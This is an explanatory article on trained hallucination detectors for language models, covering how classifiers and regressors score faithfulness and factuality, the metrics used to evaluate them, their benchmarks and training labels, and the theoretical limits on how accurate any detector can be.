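# Trained hallucination detectors: how classifiers and regressors score factuality, and how they depend on the knowledge available to them

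## What a trained hallucination detector is and what it can know

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text, but some of it is false. A trained hallucination detector is a second model that takes text from the first, called the generator, and outputs a label ("hallucinated" or "correct") or a number, such as the probability that the text contains an error. Developers train it on texts with known labels, much as they would train a spam filter. They use detectors to filter a generator's answers before anyone reads them, and to compare generators without paying people to check every sentence. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid annotators about $4 for each short biography they checked.

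A detector can judge a claim using only the text in its input, the information stored in its parameters, and what it learned from its training labels. When none of these contains the answer, the detector can still output a confident score, but the score is a guess. Much of the research on detectors is about distinguishing such guesses from scores based on knowledge.

### Faithfulness and factuality

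A hallucination is content in a generator's output that is false or that the designated source does not support. The first is a failure of factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world at a stated time. The second is a failure of faithfulness, a separate property, which is agreement with a source text supplied to the generator, such as an article to summarise.

An output can be true without being faithful to its source, and it can also be faithful to a source that is wrong. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would stand for mayor of London but didn't give the year of the election. A summarisation model wrote "2016 London mayoral election". The year was correct, but nothing in the article supported it. *HalluLens* (Bang,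 Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics take place on Mars. If a user asks where the Games were according to the document, the answer "Mars" is faithful but false. In the paper's example, the generator answers "Paris", which is true but unfaithful.

In practice, unsupported content is often false as well. Annotators working for Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the additions with no basis in the article were wrong. A detector of unfaithful text will therefore also catch a good deal of false text. The overlap depends on the generator, however. Summarisers pretrained on large amounts of general text made additions that were true more often than those of the other summarisers, and a generator that stores more facts will produce more harmless additions like "2016".

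Researchers disagree about whether factual errors count as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues argue that they do not. If a generator's training data end in September 2023 and it later names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, they would call the answer out of date but not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts factual errors as hallucinations too. It judges an output against whatever the evaluator has chosen to treat as true, with a rule for settling conflicts between sources. If a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a summarisation researcher would mark the reply that Holmes is fictional and has no address as an error, while someone testing general knowledge would mark it correct. Whoever writes a detector's training labels makes this choice, and the detector then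 applies it everywhere.

### Detectors that map an input straight to a score

Researchers call a detector discriminative when it goes directly from an input to a label or score and writes no text along the way. In symbols, training picks the parameters θ of a function

s = f_θ(x, y, E)

where x is the user's request, y is the generator's answer, E is any evidence text that comes with them (possibly none), and s is a number between 0 and 1, which can stand for the probability that y contains a hallucination. Training adjusts θ until s lies close to the labels on the training examples. Some detectors, called probes, take the generator's internal states in place of its text.

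Other methods don't fit a detector to hallucination labels. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed in plain language. The "blind judge" in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) receives a question and an answer with no reference material, and returns a probability with written reasons. Resampling methods repeat the same request to the generator and measure how well its responses agree. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) drew 20 extra samples for each passage, reasoning that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while its inventions will vary. This method misses a falsehood that the generator repeats every time. Claim-splitting pipelines such as FActScore break an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each, check each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and report the fraction that the source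 supports. All these methods take more computation than a single pass through a small classifier. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) count one long generation per answer for a judge that reasons over the whole source document, and five generations for their version of resampling.

The boundaries between trained detectors and other methods are loose. Oukelmoun and colleagues' system uses a language model to split the answer into claims, then a trained classifier with 435 million parameters to compare each claim with pieces of the source. One variant of SelfCheckGPT also passes its samples to a trained classifier. Such a classifier may be faster but work in fewer settings. In *Mycelium*, a review of detection methods and benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) observe that more supervision often raises accuracy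 on familiar data but makes a detector harder to transfer to new generators, subjects and definitions.

### Where a detector's knowledge comes from

In an invented example, a detector scores the claim "The lithographer Marta Oleander was born in Graz." Oleander was actually born in Linz, and little has been printed about her. The detector could draw on evidence in its input, on parametric knowledge (what a model has stored in its parameters during training), or on regularities in its training labels.

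Relevant evidence is the most powerful of these. If the claim comes with a biographical dictionary entry that says "born in Linz", the detector only has to compare two place names, which even a small model that has never encountered the name Oleander can do. If the entry covers her career but omits her birthplace, the verdict is "unsupported". That settles faithfulness but not factuality, since she might still have been born in Graz. And if the dictionary is mistaken, or describes a different Marta Oleander, even a flawless comparison gives a wrong verdict about the world. Min and colleagues build this limit into their definition, which concerns support by a chosen source, not global truth. Of 30 statements in their study that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia, one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia, and in three cases the annotators had missed support, typically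 because it was not on the subject's own page.

Without evidence, the detector judges the claim closed-book, and how much knowledge it can draw on depends heavily on its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 language models on questions graded by obscurity. Among the open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy, and newer models did not measurably outperform older ones of the same size. At that rate, a 435-million-parameter classifier would score nearly 48 points below a 435-billion-parameter model. This is a rough guide at best, because the rate comes from models that answer questions, while a classifier only has to recognise a claim. Greater size would not help with the Oleander claim. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield and one real work of a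 computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

A model may also store a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and separated facts that a model could complete in their original context from facts that it could produce in answer to a question. Gemma3-1B, a model with one billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95–98%, but could not reliably answer questions about 26–34% without first reasoning through intermediate steps. Gemini-3-Pro recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most visited Wikipedia pages, but 63.3% of those from the least visited.

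The researchers also found that nearly all the models did worse when a question was reversed to ask for a fact's subject, but the gap disappeared when the models could pick the answer from a list. This result favours detectors, because they only have to recognise a fact, which is easier than recalling it. Another result is less favourable. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models built for such reasoning could not produce directly, but a classifier that outputs its score in a single pass cannot reason first.

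Generators are also less reliable on obscure subjects. Min and colleagues found that the share of supported facts in ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% to 16% as the people became less well known. A closed-book detector is therefore likely to have the least knowledge of the subjects its generator hallucinates about most.

Training labels can teach a detector how often claims of a given kind are wrong. If a training set has many claims about minor artists and 60% of the birthplaces are wrong, the detector can learn to assign 0.6 to any such claim, which helps an editor decide what to check first. But "born in Graz" and "born in Linz" both receive 0.6, and at most one of them is true. The labels could help the detector tell them apart only if Oleander herself appeared in the training set, and the detector would then have memorised her birthplace as parametric knowledge. Labels can also teach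 a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on truth or support. If the false examples happened to come from a generator that often gave exact dates, the detector would score claims with exact dates higher everywhere. Untrained methods can have the same problem. The prompt for the blind judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* lists "suspiciously specific details" as the first warning sign, although a true birth date is as specific as a false one.

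### Scoring the detector

To illustrate the usual measures, here are ten hypothetical outputs, ordered by a detector's score. Four contain a hallucination.

| Output | Detector's score | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | hallucinated |
| 2 | 0.85 | hallucinated |
| 3 | 0.75 | correct |
| 4 | 0.65 | hallucinated |
| 5 | 0.55 | correct |
| 6 | 0.40 | correct |
| 7 | 0.35 | hallucinated |
| 8 | 0.25 | correct |
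| 9 | 0.15 | correct |
| 10 | 0.05 | correct |

Suppose the detector flags everything with a score of 0.5 or more, which means outputs 1 to 5. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are hallucinated, here 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags, 3 of 4, or 0.75. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

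The same calculation with "correct" as the class of interest gives a precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/6 and an F1 of 0.73. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, here 0.70. Averaging lowers the score of a detector that gets a passable F1 on one class by assigning every output to it. A detector that flags all ten outputs has an F1 of 0.57 on the hallucinated class but 0 on the correct class, so its macro-F1 is 0.29.

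AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated output above a random correct one. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. Outputs 1 and 2 each outrank all six correct outputs, output 4 outranks five of them and output 7 outranks three, which makes 20 pairs out of 24 and an AUROC of 0.83. Chance is 0.5. If the threshold drops to 0.3, precision falls to 0.57 and recall rises to 1.00, but AUROC stays where it was. (Macro-F1 also stays at 0.70, by coincidence: the F1 scores of the two classes swap values.)

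Precision depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are hallucinated, which is 40% in the table. Suppose the detector kept its hit rate and false-alarm rate at the 0.5 threshold but scored 1,200 outputs of which only 60 (5%) were hallucinated. It would catch 45 of those and wrongly flag 380 of the 1,140 correct ones, so precision would be about 0.11, with recall and AUROC unchanged. The base rate in a test set can be much higher. In the passages that Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write, 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained an inaccuracy, so flagging every sentence would give a precision of 0.73.

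### Tests inside and outside the training domain

For an in-domain test, researchers score the detector on examples held back from its training dataset. The subjects, generator and labelling rules stay the same, so a shortcut that worked in training also works in the test. An out-of-domain test uses subjects, tasks or datasets that played no part in training or tuning, such as medical answers for a detector trained on news summaries. Results can differ sharply between the two tests. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that every method it examined, all built on a generator's internal signals, did no better than chance on unfamiliar data.

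Such a fall can have several causes. The detector may lack facts about the new subject, or a shortcut may have stopped working. The new dataset's labels may also follow a different definition of an error, so that the "2016" in the mayoral summary counts as an error in one dataset and as correct in the other. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark (the fixed set of labelled test items) together. They add that errors written specifically for a dataset can differ from those a generator makes in ordinary use.

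Telling these causes apart takes more than one kind of evidence. A proof can show that no detector, however large, will be right about both of two cases with identical inputs and opposite labels, but not how often such cases arise. Experimenters can measure how much of a detector's accuracy comes from evidence by adding, removing or replacing a passage while holding the claims and the detector fixed. If accuracy barely changes when the passage is removed, the detector must be relying on stored facts or shortcuts. A successful probe on hidden states shows that they contain a signal correlated with the label, but further experiments are needed to determine whether that signal is truth or only the generator's familiarity with the topic. Audits of benchmarks, in which researchers recheck labels or train a classifier on the claim alone, show how much of a good score a detector could earn without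 checking anything. Trials on new domains and production data come closest to actual use. They can show whether a detector works in a particular setting, but on their own they seldom show why.

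## How classifiers and regressors that read text are built

A trained detector that reads text usually has two parts. A pretrained language model turns the text into vectors, and a small output layer, the head, turns a vector into a label or a score. Developers normally train both parts together on labelled examples. (For a probe, they leave the language model unchanged and fit only the head.)

### From two texts to one score

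To check the invented claim that Marta Oleander was born in Graz against a dictionary entry that gives her birthplace as Linz, the developer joins the entry and the claim into one sequence, with a marker between them. Software splits the sequence into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an encoder converts each token into a vector. An encoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, in which each token's vector can draw on the tokens before and after it. After several layers, the vector for "Graz" in the claim also carries information about "Linz" in the entry. If the network encoded the two texts separately, it would have to compress the whole entry into a vector before comparing it with the claim.

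The head needs one vector for the whole sequence. Developers often take the final vector of a special token at the start, or average the vectors of all the tokens. This is the pooled vector h, which has 768 numbers in a small encoder such as DeBERTa-v3-base. A classification head multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per class, adds a vector b, and converts the results into probabilities:

z = Wh + b

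p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The second line is the softmax function. If z is 1.2 for "hallucinated" and −0.4 for "correct", the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.17. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where y is the true class. The loss here is 0.18 if the claim is hallucinated and 1.78 if it is correct. The slope of the loss with respect to each z_k is p_k minus 1 for the true class and p_k for any other, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections. These corrections pass back through the head into the encoder.

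In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) joined each question, source and answer into one input and fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base to detect hallucinations. They trained it for three passes over 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request. On 4,500 held-out examples, the detector reached an F1 of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977.

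A regression head outputs one number, s = w·h + b, and training minimises the squared error (s − t)², where t is the target. This suits graded labels. In SHROOM, a 2024 competition, five annotators judged each output, so an output that three of them marked as hallucinated has a target of 0.6. Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, fine-tuned the same detector twice, once on the majority verdict and once on the share of annotators who saw no hallucination. They took the label from one version and the graded score from the other.

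With enough data, the two losses lead to the same scores. Suppose the encoder cannot distinguish between the training claims in a group, and a fraction q of them are hallucinated. The average squared error for a score s is q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s², which is smallest at s = q. The average cross-entropy for a probability p is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q. Either head therefore learns to give every claim in the group the fraction that are hallucinated, like the 0.6 for the birthplaces of minor artists. The losses differ more on confident mistakes. If a detector gives a hallucinated claim a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, while the squared error is 0.98 and can't exceed 1 for scores between 0 and 1. A few wrong labels can therefore affect the training of a classifier more than that of a regressor.

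Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold. Grigoriadou and colleagues used 0.5 for one detector and 0.8 for another, because 0.8 gave the best accuracy on a trial set of 80 examples. The choice matters more when scores are too extreme, as they often are after fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides z by a constant chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out labels better. Chundru and Biswas found a constant of 1.69, which would turn the 0.83 above into 0.72. This scaling doesn't change F1 at the 0.5 threshold, because no score crosses 0.5, but a claim at 0.83 would no longer reach a threshold of 0.8.

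### Heads that mark spans

A token-level head applies the same small layer to each token's vector h_i instead of to the pooled vector, so each token gets its own probability. These probabilities help an editor find the words to fix, which a single score for the whole answer doesn't do.

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built a detector of this type for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the generator with the question. They trained it on RAGTruth, a dataset of about 18,000 generated answers, summaries and business reviews in which people marked the unsupported words. In one example, an answer about quartiles says that the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, while the source has "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)". The annotators marked only "highest 75%", so those tokens get the label 1 and the rest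 of the answer gets 0. The loss ignores the tokens of the source and the question. A single label for the whole answer would not identify the unsupported words, and the network would have to learn to locate them without that information. In use, the detector joins neighbouring tokens into a span if each has a probability above 0.5 of being unsupported.

Hallucinated tokens are rare. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 marked spans in RAGTruth's 2.3 million tokens, with a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4, so only about 5% of the tokens are in marked spans. Because a detector that marked nothing would be about 95% accurate, researchers report precision and recall on the marked tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines these by the overlap between the detector's tokens and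 the annotators'. If annotators marked five tokens and a detector flags eight, including four of those five, its precision is 0.50, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.62. If the detector were scored only on whether the answer contains a hallucination, the same output would count as fully correct.

This helps to explain why the larger LettuceDetect model has an F1 of 79.2% on whole answers but 58.9% on spans, which Kovács and Recski scored by character overlap. Disagreement between annotators may explain some of the remaining gap. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a competition on marking hallucinated spans in 14 languages, reports high disagreement among its annotators about where the spans are.

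### Detectors that receive no evidence

A developer can also build a closed-book detector with the same encoder and head, though a small encoder stores few facts.

*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) uses more output from the generator in place of the missing evidence. The generator answered each question up to ten times, and a separate model estimated how far each answer agreed with or contradicted the others and how well it fitted the question. A classifier then learned to predict hallucination from these estimates, in some versions together with the text. To make training labels, a language model with 32 billion parameters compared each answer with a reference answer. The classifier never receives the reference answer, so it can only learn how often a pattern of disagreement goes with an error. As with SelfCheckGPT, errors that the generator repeats are hard to catch.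 On questions from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, with three answers per question, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.60 for answers by Llama-3-70B to 0.89 for answers by the smaller Llama-3-8B.

A detector trained with evidence will also run without it. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source from their test inputs, F1 fell only to 0.82, which suggests that the detector could infer many of the labels from the answers alone.

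### Long sources, chunks and averages

Many encoders accept only 512 tokens, while the examples in RAGTruth average 801 tokens and run to 2,632. The crudest solution is to cut the source, as *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* does for one of its features, keeping only the first 400 words. If the support for a claim comes at word 600, the detector will treat the claim as unsupported, however well it compares texts. Newer encoders remove much of this problem. Kovács and Recski built LettuceDetect on ModernBERT, which can accept 8,192 tokens, though they set the limit at 4,096.

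The other common solution is to split the source into chunks, score the claim against each chunk and keep the highest score. SCALE, which Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, used as a baseline, works this way. When the answer has several sentences, detectors such as SummaC and AlignScore find the best chunk for each sentence and then average over the sentences:

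S = (1/n) Σ_i max_j a(c_j, y_i)

Here a(c_j, y_i) is the support that chunk c_j gives to sentence y_i, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of sentences. A high S means the answer is well supported, unlike a high value of the scores above. Suppose a long article on Oleander is split into three chunks, and a generator has written four sentences about her.

| Sentence | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Best |
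|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Graz. | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| She studied in Vienna. | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| She exhibited in Prague in 1911. | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| She opened a press in 1920. | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The average is (0.06 + 0.95 + 0.92 + 0.97) / 4 = 0.725. The answer therefore passes at a threshold of 0.5, or even 0.7, although the detector caught the wrong birthplace and scored it 0.06. A single error lowers the average less in a longer answer. With nineteen sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.06, the average is 0.91.

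Taking the lowest sentence score instead would catch the birthplace, but it causes false alarms in long answers. If the detector wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and these errors are independent, it will reject 64% of fully supported twenty-sentence answers (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reporting each sentence's score separately avoids both problems if the user doesn't need a single number.

Choosing the best chunk can fail when a sentence combines facts from different chunks. If the article gives the date of Oleander's marriage in chunk 1 and her husband's name in chunk 3, no single chunk supports a sentence that states both. A chunk that contradicts the claim also has no effect if another seems to support it. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scientific dataset with stricter annotation rules, which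 require that at least one passage support the claim and none contradict it.

### Where the labels come from

Much of a detector's early training comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs for this task, from which a detector learns, for instance, that "born in Linz" rules out "born in Graz". For *SIRIN*, a toolkit for testing detectors, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) trained two encoders to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. DeBERTa-v3-large, which had already been trained on NLI data, reached an AUROC of 91.3%, while a ModernBERT model without that training stayed at 50.0%, or chance. The encoders differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test of NLI. NLI training alone is seldom enough. The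 NLI version of Chundru and Biswas's encoder had an AUROC of 0.65 on HaluEval before it was trained on any HaluEval data.

Developers can make more labeled examples without paying anyone to check them by corrupting correct text. A program swaps a name or a number, or inserts a "not", and the detector learns to find edits of that kind. Zhang and colleagues compared errors in real GPT-4 replies with errors in three training sets. About 5% of the real errors introduced a new entity, such as a person or a film, compared with 68% in FADE, a set built by altering entities. More than half of the real errors attached an unsupported attribute to an entity already in the conversation.

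Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite actual replies, once to make them faithful and once to make them hallucinated. They trained T5-base, a 223-million-parameter model, separately on each dataset and tested it on 312 human-labelled replies. Macro-F1 was 0.625 after training on FADE, 0.702 on HaluEval and 0.762 on the rewritten replies. When people checked a sample of the rewrites, only 51% of those labelled faithful actually were. Realistic errors in the training data seem to have mattered more than accurate labels, though the lead over HaluEval is uncertain because the test set is so small.

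Model-written errors can also cover languages and subjects that nobody has paid people to annotate. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used a language model to write false answers with the wrong tokens already marked, which produced training data in Danish and Icelandic. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained MiniCheck-7B, an existing detector, on synthetic claims about financial documents. F1 rose from 67 to 86 on data of the same kind but only from 60 to 71 and from 53 to 61 on two other financial datasets, so part of the improvement probably came from familiarity with how the synthetic claims were written.

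Human annotation of real outputs gives a detector examples of the errors that generators actually make. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.20 per short reply for these labels, compared with $0.008 for a synthetic one, and Li and colleagues report that annotation took an average of seven minutes per scientific claim. A detector trained on these labels also learns the annotators' habits, such as how strictly they judge loose paraphrase.

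Finally, a larger model can label the training data. In HalluCounter, labels from a 32-billion-parameter model matched human labels on 89.4% of 500 answers, compared with 69.4% for simple string matching. The smaller detector learns to reproduce the larger model's verdicts, including the wrong ones. It can learn to make verdicts that depend on comparing two texts, but where the larger model relied on a fact in its own memory, the detector can learn only what sort of claim tends to be rejected.

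### From FactCC to LettuceDetect

The best-known detectors of the past six years differ mainly in their labels and in how they divide up the text. FactCC (2020) was an encoder trained on news-article sentences that a program had altered by rule. SummaC (2022) reused existing NLI models. These had learned from pairs of short texts and did badly on whole documents, so SummaC split both the source and the summary into sentences and combined the scores as shown above. AlignScore (2023) used larger chunks and about 4.7 million training examples from seven kinds of task, including question answering and paraphrase. Because the labels came in different forms, it had a regression head as well as two classification heads.

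The work on MiniCheck (2024) focused on its training data, for which a large language model wrote claims that could be checked only by combining several sentences. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review, reports that the version with 770 million parameters scored 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets for checking claims against documents, where GPT-4 scored 75.3%. A later version with 7 billion parameters was trained on text written by Llama-3.1-405B. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes this version's lead over much bigger models to the selection of training data.

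Vectara's HHEM began as a DeBERTa-v3-base encoder trained on NLI and then on summaries that people had labelled for consistency with their sources. It outputs a number from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent). Grigoriadou and colleagues adapted it to SHROOM. LettuceDetect (2025) combined a long-context encoder with a token-level head and trained on human-marked spans, without any NLI training. Its larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU. It reached an F1 of 79.2% on RAGTruth, compared with 65.4% for Luna, an earlier encoder trained on labels from GPT-4, 83.9% for RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo found 98% of the hallucinated answers, but more than half of the answers it flagged contained no hallucinations.

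### The strongest detectors of 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact now has a test set of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. It scores detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Random guessing scores 50%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the highest published averages as of 15 November 2026. The last row of the table shows the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck for comparison, with scores from *HalluGuard* (2025).

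| Detector | Parameters | Average (%) | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not listed | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | not listed | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 60.1 |
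| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4 | 65.5 | 59.2 |

The newer entries are decision models, a type of product that several companies released in 2026. Like a classifier, a decision model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and writes no text, but it accepts any closed question, not only those about hallucination. Increasing the size from 7 to 27 billion parameters raised the score by about two points. The 95% interval that Hobbs and Hinson calculate for their own system is also about two points wide, so the order within the table means little. All seven detectors score close to 60% on ExpertQA, which suggests that size isn't what limits their scores there.

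GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's commercial pipeline, also averages 79.5%. It splits each claim into parts and checks them with three models. Its clearest advantage is on AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 76.5% and no single model in the table reaches 68%. The claims in that dataset are summaries of several sentences, and the sources are full news articles. GauntletScore accepts a claim only if its parts hold, so one false sentence is enough to reject a summary that is otherwise true.

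Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared five decision models with the general-purpose language model GPT-6 Sol. On 2,675 RAGTruth responses, with a source to check against, Perplexity's Decider and GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but Decider cost $0.09 in total and GPT-6 Sol cost $10.97. Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. If 5% of responses were hallucinated and these rates held, about half of Decider's flags would be right, compared with about one in seven of GPT-6 Sol's. Without a source, on claims that contradict known facts, Decider scored 78.9% and GPT-6 Sol 81.6%. Closed-book detection is clearly more feasible for models of this size than for small encoders, although many of the errors in that test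 were deliberately generated with GPT-4o.

Small encoders have fallen behind on some tasks. Parchiev and colleagues fine-tuned three detectors on RAGTruth and compared them with GPT-5.4-mini without fine-tuning. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Text from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 80.2 | 62.2 | 79.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
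| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93.5 | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 88.8 | 82.0 | 86.8 |

Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, scored 76.1% on question answering before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on labels contributed a lot to its lead. On a separate span-marking test, the three fine-tuned models had similar F1 scores, between 73.2% and 74.8%.

Much of the gap behind the encoders' low scores in the table can't come from their size or from missing knowledge. LettuceDetect's larger version and the encoder in SIRIN are both ModernBERT-large trained on RAGTruth, but LettuceDetect's F1 on summaries is 59.7%, against 27.5% for SIRIN's encoder. On question answering the figures are 70.2% and 48.9%. Parchiev and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, while Kovács and Recski trained on labels for every token. Either difference in training could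 be responsible.

### When small encoders beat prompted language models

The SciHal competition of 2025 produced the opposite ranking. Its organisers, from the publisher Elsevier, extracted 4,592 claims from answers to 488 research questions, which were based on queries to the company's AI research assistant. They then used a language model to introduce errors into 65% of the claims. Each claim came with up to 20 abstracts of scientific papers, and entrants had to decide whether these supported the claim, contradicted it or left it unverifiable. The organisers scored entries by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size.

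Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, won with a vote among three fine-tuned encoders, which scored 0.62 on the final test. They also compared individual models on half of the test data. A DeBERTa-v3-large trained on 885,242 NLI pairs before fine-tuning scored 0.57, while a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which is much larger but had no NLI training, scored 0.50. Prompted without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 and GPT-4o 0.43. Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, found similar results. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.58, and Qwen3-8B with a few worked examples in its prompt scored 0.45. They also classified claims by combining similarity scores between separately encoded texts with the output of an NLI model, which scored at most 0.51.

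The encoders' advantage came from how the test claims were chosen and labelled, not from greater knowledge of science. The test set included only claims on which the organisers' language model had disagreed with an expert, which put other language models at a disadvantage. These claims were also hard for people. When a second expert labelled the disputed half of the dataset, the two experts agreed on 55% of the claims. Schopf and colleagues found very similar claims with different labels. If a claim added something that the abstracts did not mention, annotators sometimes labelled it unverifiable, as the definitions required, and sometimes a contradiction. A prompted model that applies the definitions consistently will lose points on such cases, while a fine-tuned model can learn what the annotators tended to do. DeBERTa scored 0.50 after training on claims where the expert and the language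 model had agreed, and 0.57 after training on a smaller set of disputed claims.

The organisers had also divided the data by claim, so every test question had appeared in the training data. The result for prompting depended on the prompt and the model. One team used only prompted language models, asked them for a detailed error type before the final label, and scored 0.58 on the final test.

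## Theory: what can be decided from a given input and a given set of labels

Schopf and colleagues found very similar claims with different labels in the SciHal data. No detector, however large, can be right about all such claims. A short calculation gives the lowest error rate that any detector can reach with the information it has, accounting for both missing evidence and inconsistent labels.

### The lowest error rate that an input allows

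Let z be everything a detector has to go on when it judges a claim: the text in its input and whatever its parameters store about the subject. Let p(z) be the probability that the claim is true given z. If the detector answers "correct", it is wrong with probability 1 − p(z). If it answers "hallucinated", it is wrong with probability p(z). The better of these answers is wrong with probability min(p(z), 1 − p(z)), so the average error rate of any detector is at least

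E[min(p(z), 1 − p(z))]

where E[ ] stands for the average over all the claims it has to judge. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. A better loss function or a cleverer head can bring a detector closer to this minimum, but only a change in z can lower the minimum itself.

Suppose a detector can't distinguish between the claims in a group of claims about minor artists, and 70% of them are true. Its best policy is to label them all correct, which is wrong 30% of the time. Giving a score instead of a label doesn't avoid the problem, because every claim would get the same hallucination score of 0.3.

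Now suppose each claim comes with a passage, and the passages correctly settle 80% of the claims. The detector only has to guess on the other 20%. If 70% of those are true, guessing "true" is wrong for 30% of them, so the detector's overall error rate falls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

Extra input can never raise the minimum error rate, because an ideal detector could ignore it. Mathematically, p(z) is the average of the probabilities the detector would have after reading each possible passage. Because min(p, 1 − p) is concave, its average over the passages can't exceed its value at p(z). For example, a passage might divide the artists' claims into two equal groups, one 95% true and the other 45% true. The best answers are wrong for 5% of the first group and 45% of the second, which averages 25%, compared with 30% without the passage.

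Real detectors can do worse with more input. Suppose 30% of claims are false and 40% of passages are misleading, meaning they support a false claim or contradict a true one. A detector that always follows its passage will be wrong 40% of the time, but with no passages it could call every claim correct and be wrong only 30% of the time. If passages mislead equally often about true and false claims, 78% of claims with a supporting passage are true, and so are 61% of those with a contradicting one. An ideal detector, which accounts for the passages' unreliability, would therefore still call every claim correct and keep its error rate at 30%. The extra ten points of error come from relying too much on the passages. Poor retrieval has lowered accuracy in at least one experiment on real detectors.

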